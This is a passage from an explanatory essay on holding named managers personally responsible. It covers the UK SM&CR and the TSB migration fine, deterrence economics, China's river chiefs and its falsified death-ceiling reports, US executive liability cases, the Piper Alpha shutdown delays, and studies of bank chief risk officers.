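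The PRA had one set of hard records, which covered bonuses. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events after which they cut the variable pay of someone responsible, though older pay rules may explain these cuts.

The evaluation also turned up some problems:

- Half the firms thought that the industry had become more averse to risk. This may be partly what Parliament wanted after the crisis, but the survey could not show whether managers were turning down reckless ideas or useful ones.
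- Firms were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contained a criticism. A system designed to stop people with bad records from moving between banks may also have punished people for minor mistakes.
- Regulators could approve a manager for a limited time, or on condition that they acquired a missing skill. In four and a half years they granted 24 time-limited approvals and no conditional ones. The law requires them to publish a formal notice each time, which seems to have put candidates off.

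### Sixteen notifications

A firm must notify the regulator when it issues a formal written warning to someone, suspends or dismisses them, or cuts their pay for breaking the conduct rules. In the four and a half years to October 2020, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers and 104 about certified staff.

Sixteen notifications against 7,850 functions is about 0.2% over the four and a half years, or one notification a year for roughly every 2,200 functions. At that rate, a bank with twenty senior management functions would report one about every 110 years.

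The true rate per person is somewhat higher, because some managers hold more than one function. If managers held two on average, the rate would double to about one in 1,100 a year. Notifications would still be rare after correcting for this and for the shorter time that insurers spent under the full regime than banks did.

This number is weak evidence of how often senior managers misbehaved. A notification happens only if the firm discovers a problem, decides that it broke a conduct rule, and punishes the person for it. The count could be low because managers behaved well, because firms treated misconduct as poor performance, or because managers left before anyone reached a decision. The PRA said it was difficult to know the right level, though it thought this one "appears modest".

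The bonus records give some reason to suspect that firms reported too little. Firms cut a responsible person's pay after nearly 400 events in five years, but sent only 120 notifications about senior managers and certified staff in a similar period. The gap is large, although the two figures cover different dates and a pay cut is grounds for a notification only if the person broke a conduct rule.

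Investigations were uncommon too. Between January 2016 and the evaluation, the PRA opened cases against 26 individuals, and 16 were still open. Because cases take years, most of the finished ones concerned conduct under the older rules. The best-known early fine under the new rules was the £642,430 that the two regulators imposed in 2018 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. The fine punished his own actions rather than a failure to control an area he was in charge of.

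The legal scholar Eleanore Hickman criticised the regime in 2022. In a later paper from 2025, based on interviews, the lack of enforcement appears to matter mainly as a signal. This is plausible because few managers know the odds of an investigation, but they notice whether people like them get into trouble. On this view, a regulator would not need many cases, but it would need some that other managers hear about and recognise as something that could happen to them.

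The PRA's defence is that supervision matters more than enforcement in this regime. Sam Woods, who then led the PRA, told bankers in 2018 that his staff would ask, for each priority, "which senior manager is on the hook". A supervisor who knows whom to ask can get a problem fixed in weeks, while a fine may take five years and comes after the damage is done. Firms seem to value this clarity. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reported a widespread wish to simplify the regime without undermining its benefits.

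Both sides may be right for a time. Supervisors' questions work better if managers expect consequences for not having a good answer, and that expectation could weaken. The PRA noted in 2020 that firms' initial nervousness about the regime had faded as they became familiar with it. The PRA saw this as good news, but managers would also have become less nervous if they had learned that punishment was unlikely.

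### TSB's new computer system

TSB, a high-street bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it onto a British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and run the new platform.

In October 2015 TSB hired Carlos Abarca as its chief information officer. He had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he now had to oversee a business he used to lead. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), which explains why the regulator fined him, describes in detail how he carried out that oversight.

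There was little doubt that Abarca was responsible for the move. His statement of responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and the design and management of the move. He shared responsibility for the PRA's outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but the relationship with SABIS was his responsibility. The bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would make its systems unstable. He also had real power, since he chaired the committee that oversaw delivery and was instrumental in postponing the move when TSB was clearly not going to be ready by November 2017.

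The first warnings came when TSB moved a few services early, including its mobile app, cash machines and fast payments, and had problems with each. In October 2017 Abarca helped write a report that concluded that testing had missed some of the faults and that recovery had been too slow. The same month, the chief risk officer reported to the board that TSB still could not understand the full risk in SABIS's service. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, with whom TSB had no direct contracts for this work. Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

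On 4 April 2018, less than three weeks before the move, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. Three did so almost at once. SABIS wrote to Abarca on 5 April, mentioning that some tests were unfinished but that it felt "comfortable" about them. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day the board was meeting to decide whether to commit to the move and give up its fallback, a separate copy of the Lloyds systems. All but one of the assurances came with caveats about work still to be done.

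Abarca knew that some tests were outstanding when he received these assurances. He did not ask for firmer assurances afterwards or check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. On 17 April he signed an attestation for the board. Its single paragraph on SABIS stated that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it would meet its obligations, and ended with "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The memorandum recommending the move was 972 pages long, but the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

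The suppliers had reassured SABIS, SABIS had reassured Abarca, and Abarca reassured the board. Sub-certification of company accounts can go wrong in the same way. The assurances also became less qualified at each step. SABIS had written that it did not expect to find any cause for concern, but the directors were told that SABIS was ready.

TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, along with technology in the branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The immediate causes were mostly faults in the system's configuration, code and capacity.

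Five years later the PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB followed the outsourcing rules. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at 15% of the £777,357 he had earned in the year before the move, then took off 30% because he settled early, so he paid £81,620.

The PRA and FCA had already fined TSB a combined £48.65 million, and Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of that. His own income is a better measure of how much the fine hurt him, and the fine was about a tenth of his annual pay. The PRA could have raised it to deter others but decided not to.

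The regime worked well for identifying someone to hold responsible. Abarca could not plausibly argue that SABIS was somebody else's concern, and the PRA could fine him for not asking questions without having to show that he knew the answers. It was less effective at preventing problems, since Abarca had the duty and the authority, and could expect to have to explain himself, but still accepted a letter he should have challenged.

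More questions from Abarca might have exposed the faults or delayed the move, but it is uncertain because many other people were examining the programme. Outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on it, and TSB's risk department and internal auditors both gave the board their opinions. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, which is a weaker claim than saying he could have prevented it.

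### Halving the burden

By 2025 the government was more worried about the regime's cost, and it agreed with the two regulators to aim for a 50% cut in the burden on firms as part of a plan for economic growth. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports on 58 responses to the government's consultation. Large firms complained that annual certification meant thousands of individual assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority defended certification, saying it made people below the top level feel accountable, and some feared standards would slip at smaller firms without it.

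The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026 and were modest. Firms now have up to six months to tell regulators about changes to responsibilities maps and statements of responsibilities. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, the firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor, whereas it previously had to obtain approval within that time. Criminal records checks stay valid for six months rather than three, according to the FCA (2026).

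Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. The government wants to take certification out of the law, let firms merely notify regulators of some senior appointments, and repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and for reporting breaches. Regulators could then write their own rules on these subjects. The Financial Services and Markets Bill would make these changes. It started in the House of Lords in May 2026, and the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page showed it in the Commons in late November, not yet law.

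The regulators have not waited for it. On 22 October 2026 they published proposals for using the new powers, which would abolish certification. The PRA would still expect firms to take reasonable steps to keep people without integrity out of the jobs concerned, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA puts the annual cost of complying with the regime at £434.5 million and expects it to fall by about 53%.

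Chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need approval. Heads of internal audit and the chairs of several board committees would not, but they would have the same duties once in post. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for approval. This could still matter even though the PRA had never formally refused anyone by 2020, because the prospect of an interview may have discouraged firms from putting forward weak candidates.

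One proposal would abolish Abarca's category of senior manager, which covers people in overall charge of an area who hold none of the other listed functions. Regulators think firms have overused it. The National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) describes the change as applying to firms that only the FCA regulates, whereas A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) also discusses its effect on banks and insurers. If it applies to banks, someone else will have to take over these managers' duties. Fewer senior managers would be easier to supervise, but each would answer for more of the business and probably know less about each part.

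Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026) reports that the FCA acknowledges its proposals could introduce risk and has asked whether it should keep parts of certification. Katten describes the regulators' general approach as removing requirements where the evidence does not show that the benefits outweigh the costs. This test favours removal, because firms can measure what they spend on certification but not how much misconduct it prevents.

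The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The regulators hope to publish final rules by the end of June and bring them in about six months later, if Parliament has passed the bill by then.

Some firms also told the Treasury that the regime puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. But Hong Kong and Ireland now also have regimes that assign responsibilities to named managers, and Australia has replaced its original scheme for banks with one that also covers insurers and pension funds.

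## What a responsible person stands to lose

Carlos Abarca paid a modest fine years after TSB's failed IT migration. Whether a penalty like that makes other managers more careful depends on its size and on how likely they think they are to face one.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Since Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, economists have usually treated deterrence as the chance of being held to account multiplied by the loss that would follow.

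Suppose a manager will receive a £20,000 bonus if a new system launches on time, but she can meet the deadline only by skipping the last month of tests. (The numbers are invented.) If the system causes serious harm and investigators trace it to her decision, she will lose £400,000 in penalties, legal costs and future earnings. She puts the chance of this at 2%, because the system will probably work and investigators may never trace any harm to her. Her expected loss is 2% of £400,000, or £8,000, less than half the bonus.

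If her company's insurance would cover three-quarters of the £400,000, her own share falls to £100,000 and her expected loss to £2,000. If there is also a 50% chance that she will have retired or moved beyond investigators' reach before anyone discovers the problem, her chance of being penalised falls from 2% to 1% and her expected loss to £1,000, although the publicly reported penalty would still be £400,000.

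Even the £8,000 may overstate her reason to run the tests, because a penalty encourages care only to the extent that careful people can expect to avoid it. If investigators would sometimes punish her after an accident even if she had run the tests, so that testing only halved her chance of punishment, testing would save her £4,000.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed the research on ordinary crime, finds much better evidence that the likelihood of getting caught deters people than that long sentences do. People seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, even though doubling either one doubles the expected penalty. Managers may respond differently from ordinary criminals, but a regulator that rarely brings a case probably cannot make up for it by threatening larger fines.

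In practice, insurance and indemnities greatly reduce what a responsible person stands to lose. Most large companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays legal costs and settlements when someone sues their senior people, and many also promise to reimburse those people from company funds. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs with their own money.

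Some losses are harder to pass on. Nobody can serve a prison sentence on a manager's behalf, and British financial regulators do not allow firms to insure people against regulatory fines. Insurance can't restore a reputation either. Because a manager may leave before a problem comes to light, a company can hold back part of their bonus for several years so that it still has something to take away.

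### Bankers whose wives' money was at risk

Researchers can seldom observe what happens when managers in the same job have different amounts to lose, because companies and managers choose their own arrangements. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880, where the amount managers stood to lose depended on when they had married.

Under the older law, a husband took control of most of the money and movable goods his wife brought to the marriage, and his creditors could seize them. The states then passed laws that kept a wife's property separate. If a banker married after the change, his creditors could still take his own money but not his wife's. Two men running similar banks under the same regulations could therefore have quite different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

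When a national bank failed, its managers could lose money as well as their jobs. They usually owned shares in the bank, and shareholders could have to pay an additional amount up to the face value of their shares.

Banks whose managers had married after a new law took effect borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. After the Long Depression began in 1873, they lost more capital and deposits than banks whose managers had married before the law.

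Koudijs and colleagues found the strongest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. The men who married later were younger, and younger bankers may take more risks anyway, but youth alone would not explain why the size of the protected fortune mattered. They also found no evidence that limiting liability increased local investment, which it should have done if the more exposed bankers had been turning down good projects out of fear.

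This is the best evidence that personal exposure makes managers more careful, and it measures losses at banks rather than managers' opinions of themselves. But the bankers were unusually likely to have to pay after a failure, because shareholders owed the money and nobody had to prove that a particular manager had neglected a duty. A modern manager who faces a fine only after a long investigation has a much smaller expected loss, even if the maximum fine is enormous. The bankers also controlled the risk directly, since they decided who got a loan, so the result is weak evidence about people who would bear the loss but could not affect the risk.

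### An official for every river

China has tried personal responsibility on a far larger scale, with careers rather than fortunes at stake. In 2007 an algal bloom on Lake Tai fouled the tap water of Wuxi, a city of several million people. Wuxi responded by making named officials, called river chiefs, answerable for the water quality of particular stretches of river. River chiefs are usually local government or Communist Party leaders, so they have power over the factories and sewage works along the banks. Asia Society's *Water Warriors* reports that the country had more than 300,000 of them by January 2019. The river chief system is now part of national water pollution law. *Evaluating the Methods for Assessing Implementation Effects of River Chief System* (Yin, Ge and colleagues, 2022) explains that the law makes party and government heads liable for the water in their areas.

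According to Asia Society, the share of Wuxi's water that met the standard rose from 53.2% to 71.1% in a year. But the starting year, 2007, was unusually bad, and embarrassed city officials would have cleaned up the water somewhat even without river chiefs.

Shen and Jin (2018), in *The Policy Effect of Environmental Management of China's Local Government*, made a better comparison by applying difference-in-differences, the method Cunningham and colleagues used to study American auditors, to readings from centrally controlled monitoring sites. They found some early improvement in the water but no significant fall in the main pollutants, and suggested that local governments might have "whitewashed the symptoms". An official can do this cheaply by pumping air into a black, stinking river, which raises its oxygen and removes the smell while the factory upstream goes on discharging waste.

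A later study disagrees. Li, Zhou and Deng (2021), in *The Effectiveness of “River Chief System” Policy*, found improvements on every measure they tested. After adjusting for things like rainfall and sewage capacity, they estimated these changes:

| Measure | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of river chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen (more is better) | 7.72 mg/L | up 0.42 |
| Organic matter, measured by the permanganate index | 4.31 mg/L | down 0.47 |
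| Ammonia nitrogen | 0.68 mg/L | down 0.32 |

The organic matter result is statistically borderline. The ammonia result is almost suspiciously large, at nearly half the average level. The two studies may disagree because Shen and Jin studied the system as local governments were adopting it, before the central government had finished extending it nationwide. A river chief whose superiors are watching has more reason to deal with a polluting factory.

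Both studies also have to separate the effect of river chiefs from other changes affecting China's water. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in June 2026 that the share of the population covered by wastewater treatment rose from 34.3% in 2000 to 98.1% in 2022, and that oxygen recovered more in provinces that invested more in sewers. According to figures from the same research on EurekAlert!, oxygen in rivers rose by an average of 0.93 mg/L per decade. At that rate, rivers would gain the 0.42 mg/L in the table about every four and a half years. However, some of the sewers may have been built because a river chief pushed for them, and any oxygen gains from those sewers would be part of the river chiefs' effect.

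River chiefs have probably improved the oxygen levels, look and smell of rivers. They may also have reduced the underlying pollution, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Staying under the death ceiling

Another Chinese programme shows more clearly the difference between improving an outcome and improving its indicator. In 2004 the central government gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths, including deaths at work. Exceeding a ceiling would hurt the promotion prospects of the officials in charge. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) examined the deaths that provinces then reported.

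If officials had simply made mines and roads safer, reported death totals just above the ceiling should have been nearly as common, across many provinces and years, as totals just below it. A province with a ceiling of 500 deaths might have 480 one year and, with bad luck, 510 the next. Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category of accident, with far fewer totals just above it than expected. Accidents do not stop happening because a province has reached its limit for the year, so the most likely explanation is that officials manipulated the count.

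The programme may still have saved lives. Provinces that also gave their city officials incentives for safety had larger declines in reported deaths. City officials are closer to the mines and can do more to make them safer, but they are also better placed to falsify the reports. The break shows that some of the numbers are probably false, but it doesn't show how much of the decline is real.

Superiors who rely on self-reported numbers can promote the wrong people. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) found that Chinese mayors who reported good results in enforcing the One Child Policy were more likely to be promoted. When the same performance was assessed with a measure the mayors could not manipulate, it did not predict promotion.

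An AI company could recreate the death ceiling by accident. If its safety chief loses a bonus whenever recorded incidents exceed ten in a year, the chief may label the eleventh a "performance issue" or delay recording it until January. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised imagining being the person with the incentive and thinking about how they might manipulate the measure as well as make things safer.

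Outside measurement helps. Shen and Jin recommended independent water testers, and UC Santa Barbara's *Public participation in the management of China’s waterways improves their water quality* describes a field experiment with a similar approach. Volunteers monitored half of 160 "black and smelly" rivers in Jiangsu province for 15 months, and the researchers and a local partner passed the results to officials, the public or both. Water quality improved. Officials may have cared no more about their careers than before, but the monitoring made it harder to protect those careers with a misleading report.

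### When the loss is a criminal record

Prosecutors usually have to prove what an executive knew, which is why Richard Scrushy escaped conviction over HealthSouth's accounts. The responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law is an exception.

In the leading case, *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Food and Drug Administration inspectors had found rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and had written to Park. When they returned to Baltimore in 1972, conditions had improved, but they still found signs of rodents. Park said that he had passed the problem to the people responsible for sanitation and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive.

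Under the doctrine, prosecutors must show that a violation occurred and that the executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it. They do not have to show that the executive knew about or intended the violation. An executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. Delegating the job is not enough to avoid liability, especially after earlier warnings that the arrangement was failing.

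This test reaches senior executives, because a company's president has more authority over its warehouses than a warehouse manager does. It also removes the advantage of not knowing about a violation. But Park was fined a total of $250, and prosecutors have used the doctrine sparingly since. Its best-known recent targets were Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, whose Iowa egg company caused a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. Each was sentenced to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the doctrine has made food safer.

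Two cases against security chiefs relied on more ordinary law. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers, then demanded money. Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's security ten days earlier, in its investigation of a previous breach. He did not tell the Commission about the new one. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

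A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the Commission and concealing a crime. In 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next such defendant should expect prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Sullivan was convicted for covering up a breach, so his case does not show that a security chief risks prison for failing to prevent one.

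The SolarWinds case came closer to that. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software, which thousands of organisations installed. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Tim Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about how poor the company's security was. The case was civil, so Brown could not have gone to prison. A judge threw out most of it in July 2024, leaving mainly the claim that a security statement on the company's website was false. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot bring it again.

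Brown spent two years as a defendant without any court finding that he had done wrong. The SEC used internal warnings about weak security, including some from Brown's own presentations, as evidence that he knew the public statement was untrue. That is a reasonable way to prove knowledge, but it gives other security chiefs a reason not to put their warnings in writing, which would leave their superiors knowing less.

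Neither case reached the top of the company. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, knew about the payment to the hackers, but prosecutors did not charge him. The SEC warned SolarWinds's finance chief that it might sue him too, then sued only Brown. After the crashes involving Uber's self-driving car and Boeing's planes, prosecutors charged the car's safety driver and a Boeing pilot who dealt with the aviation regulator, but no senior executive of either company. There may have been good reasons in each case. But one would expect this pattern when liability depends on what a person knew, because the person who handles a problem leaves emails about it, while a chief executive can approve the general approach in a short conversation. Park's case reached the president because his liability depended on what he had the power to do.

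### Does liability drive good people away?

The usual objection to this is that able people will refuse jobs that could ruin them, and that those who accept will spend their time protecting themselves. There is evidence for both claims.

*Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) studies a reform in India that exposed independent directors to personal liability for their companies' misconduct, and finds that it deterred people from serving. This is better evidence than a survey in which executives say they might leave, because directors who resign have to give something up. It does not settle whether boards got worse, since directors who contributed little would also have had good reason to resign.

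The best evidence on defensive work comes from medicine. American soldiers on active duty cannot sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their families can, and so can the soldiers themselves if they are treated in a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences, along with closures of military hospitals, which changed where people were treated, to estimate how doctors treat patients who cannot sue. Spending on hospital patients was about 5% lower when they could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Liability seems to have led doctors to order extra tests and treatment that did patients little good. But 5% is much less than many doctors' complaints suggest, and these doctors still answered to the military in other ways.

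China's river chiefs imposed costs on other people. Wang, Guo and Jiang (2023), in *The river chief system and the total factor productivity in China*, found that industrial firms were less productive in areas with river chiefs. Some of that loss presumably came from reducing pollution, since a factory that treats its waste produces less for the same money. A river chief whose career depends on the river has little reason to ask whether cleaner water is worth the lost productivity.

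Among the New England bankers, by contrast, greater liability reduced reckless lending without any sign of reducing useful investment. The bankers could lower their risk by lending more carefully, whereas doctors and managers can always protect themselves with another scan or memo. People are most tempted to do defensive work when investigators will judge them by their records and the results of their work are hard to see.

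The objection is strongest when the person has little control. A security chief who can recommend repairs but can neither fund them nor delay a product until they are made faces a risk that hard work will only slightly reduce. Careful candidates will turn the job down or ask for more pay and better insurance. Cutting the penalty would make the job easier to fill, but it would not give the security chief any more power to get the repairs made.

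## Power to stop: risk officers, offshore managers and technical authorities

A company could give its security chief a written right to delay a product, but people do not always use such rights, even in an emergency. In 1988, two managers in the North Sea kept producing oil even though they had the power to stop sending it towards a burning platform.

### The platforms that kept producing

British law already required a named person to be in charge of every offshore platform. After the drilling rig *Sea Gem* collapsed in 1965, killing 13 people, an inquiry recommended that each rig have someone with the unquestioned authority of a ship's master. A 1971 Act created the post of offshore installation manager.

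On the evening of 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform 110 miles north-east of Aberdeen, restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded at about 22:00, wrecking the control room and starting an oil fire. Pipelines connected Piper, which Occidental operated, to two other producing platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan. Oil from the shared pipeline fed the fire.

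Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study of the conditions behind major accidents, gives a detailed timeline of events on Claymore based on his report.

At about 22:15 Claymore's operations superintendent, Davidson, heard from a firefighting vessel that Piper was burning. He told Claymore's manager, Sandlin, that he wanted to shut down the main oil line in case the heat made it leak into the fire. Sandlin saw that the pressure in the pipelines was steady and kept Claymore producing. Davidson asked again at 22:20, and again at 22:30, after hearing that people were in the water. Sandlin still believed Piper's pumps could control the fire.

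The telephones had failed, so Sandlin spent several minutes reaching Occidental's emergency centre by satellite. While he was speaking to MacAllan, a senior manager on shore, Davidson shouted to him across the radio room to ask about shutting down. MacAllan learned that Claymore was still connected and told Sandlin to stop production. The shutdown began at about 23:00, an hour after the first explosion. An emergency shutdown would have worked at once, but Claymore stopped gradually, over ten minutes, to avoid trouble with its compressors.

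Occidental's emergency manual allowed Sandlin to stop production on his own initiative, and he said his subordinates could have done so too. Cullen concluded that Sandlin had not wanted to take responsibility for the decision and that production on Claymore stopped because MacAllan ordered it. Sandlin disputed this. He testified that he deliberately consulted no one on shore because the decision was his, and that he made it when Davidson shouted that things had got much worse.

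Sandlin had some reason to think he should wait. The same manual assumed that staff on the platform in trouble would start any wider shutdown and tell the other platforms what to do, and he testified that he would have stopped if Piper's staff had asked. But the explosion had destroyed the room they would have called from. During a serious incident in 1984, Piper's manager had not asked Claymore to stop, so there was a precedent for carrying on. Sandlin's immediate superior also spoke to him twice that night without telling him to shut down, which Sandlin could easily have taken as approval. Neither Sandlin nor his senior staff had trained for a disaster on a connected platform. Cullen thought regular exercises would have prevented much of the confusion and delay.

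Stopping would also have cost money. A survivor told a National Academies workshop that Occidental usually closed Piper for three to six weeks in summer to test its safety valves, but kept it running during this work in 1988 because it did not want to lose the income. His account does not show what Sandlin was thinking, but managers notice what their employer will tolerate to keep producing oil.

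The fire killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Tartan's manager also kept producing while he waited for orders from shore. At about 22:20 Tartan's gas pipeline burst at Piper, releasing about three tonnes of gas a second at first, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Piper was probably beyond saving after that. Cullen thought the pipeline would probably have lasted longer if the other platforms had stopped producing oil before it burst, but he was less sure what a later shutdown could have achieved. The Chemical Engineer reports that consultants warned Occidental in 1986 that its gas pipelines would take hours to depressurise.

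The managers on Claymore and Tartan therefore had about 20 minutes in which to make much difference, and for most of that time they knew very little. Stopping promptly would not have put out the fire, but it might have given the people on Piper longer to escape.

Cullen recommended that regulations require every operator to have a procedure for stopping production when a connected platform is in trouble. His report also led to Britain's law on offshore safety cases. Researchers meanwhile studied how companies chose their platform managers. *The selection and training of offshore installation managers for crisis management*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, included a survey of 38 companies. Slaven and Flin (1994) found in *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment* that companies relied mainly on candidates' past performance, appraisals and recommendations from other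 managers. Past performance is a poor guide because someone can run a platform well for years without ever having to decide whether to shut it down. Companies began to use simulated emergencies, which at least give managers some practice at making that decision.

### Risk officers with and without standing

A bank's chief risk officer is supposed to notice and object when the bank takes dangerous risks. In 2007, while Lehman Brothers was raising its own risk limits, it moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to a post in government relations. Lehman went bankrupt the following year. One case cannot show whether a more powerful risk officer would have saved the bank, so researchers have compared many banks.

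Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) and built an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. A bank scored higher if its risk officer was a senior executive and earned more relative to the chief executive, and if the directors overseeing risk had financial experience and met often. Outsiders cannot see who wins arguments inside a bank, but a risk officer whose pay is closer to the chief executive's is probably harder to ignore.

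Banks that scored well in 2006 had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. In the version Ellul and Yerramilli published in 2013, which covers 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores also later had lower tail risk and higher profits relative to their assets. Tail risk here is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about a dozen days.

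Cautious chief executives may both appoint strong risk officers and avoid bad loans, in which case the officers may not have caused the difference. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this by using changes in risk management at similar banks, because a bank may copy its rivals even when its own appetite for risk has not changed. This helps, but the bank and its rivals faced the same markets and regulators, which could have affected the bank's risk directly.

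Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that American banks whose risk officers reported directly to the board had higher returns on equity and smaller share-price losses in the financial crisis than banks whose officers reported to the chief executive. An officer who reports to the chief executive may need the chief executive's help to tell the board that the chief executive's plan is dangerous. However, boards that want to hear from a risk officer are probably more careful anyway, which may explain some of the difference.

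Risk can also increase after a company appoints a risk officer. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) followed the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan.

The first of the researchers' two explanations concerns the risk officers' goals. Compliance staff often exaggerate legal dangers, which makes their jobs more important. In a talk described in UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), Dobbin argued that risk officers behaved differently because they had trained to maximise returns for a given level of risk. To someone with that training, a large safety margin looks like wasted money. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers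 promoted derivatives as a way to raise risk to the limit of what was allowed.

The second explanation is moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something questionable. Appointing a risk officer is visibly responsible, so a bank's other managers may feel entitled to take more chances afterwards. They may also take more chances because they mistakenly assume that someone else is now looking out for danger. Researchers cannot distinguish between these two causes using figures for a bank's derivatives. The laboratory evidence for licensing is also disputed, as some attempts to repeat the original experiments have failed.

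The derivatives may instead have come first, since a bank planning to trade more of them has good reason to hire someone who understands them. Companies whose chief executives gain from risk through stock options are also more likely to appoint a risk officer. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), an earlier version of the study, gave more prominence to chief executives and fund managers, who also had reasons to want the derivatives.

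### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used the law to study 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. They compared banks that had to create these roles with banks that already had them and, separately, with banks just below the size thresholds. They measured tail risk as Ellul and Yerramilli had, along with how much share prices moved from day to day.

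Risk fell after the law passed, but requiring a bank to have a risk officer or committee made no clear difference. The first comparison gave weak evidence that risk officers increased risk, and the second showed no effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, as with the American rule on naming audit partners.

The result is less certain for risk officers than for committees, because relatively few banks are near the $50 billion limit. The researchers also counted anyone with "risk" in an executive title as a risk officer, and could not tell whether that person reported directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, as the law required. They therefore tested the effect of having a risk officer, with little information about how much power the officer had.

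This difference explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Ellul and Yerramilli used a broader definition, under which every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, so from then on their index could vary only with how senior and well paid the officer was and how active and expert the directors were. Pernell and her colleagues studied appointments, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues did. Together, the findings suggest that appointing a risk officer does little by itself and sometimes gives a bank more confidence to take risks, but that an officer with high standing may restrain it.

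This reading is plausible but not proven. In *Risk Governance*, a doctoral thesis on 241 American banks between 2016 and 2019, Afaneh also found no link between having a risk officer and a bank's risk. Banks whose officers had served longer had less credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay their loans, but banks with more powerful officers had more. Afaneh interprets this as a sign that powerful officers were better able to manage credit risk, although the figures are equally consistent with powerful officers encouraging lending.

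High pay could have that effect too. If a risk officer is paid mostly in shares and bonuses, that pay may give them more influence but also more to gain from the risks they are supposed to question. Some officers may not want the influence. Mikes found that risk experts sometimes try to limit their own authority and responsibility, which resembles Cullen's view of Sandlin.

### Responsibility for diversity

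Dobbin also worked on a study in which giving people responsibility appeared to succeed. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. It combined a survey of each employer's diversity measures with the figures that larger companies must report to the federal government on the race and sex of their employees. This showed whether the share of women and black people in management rose after an employer adopted a particular policy.

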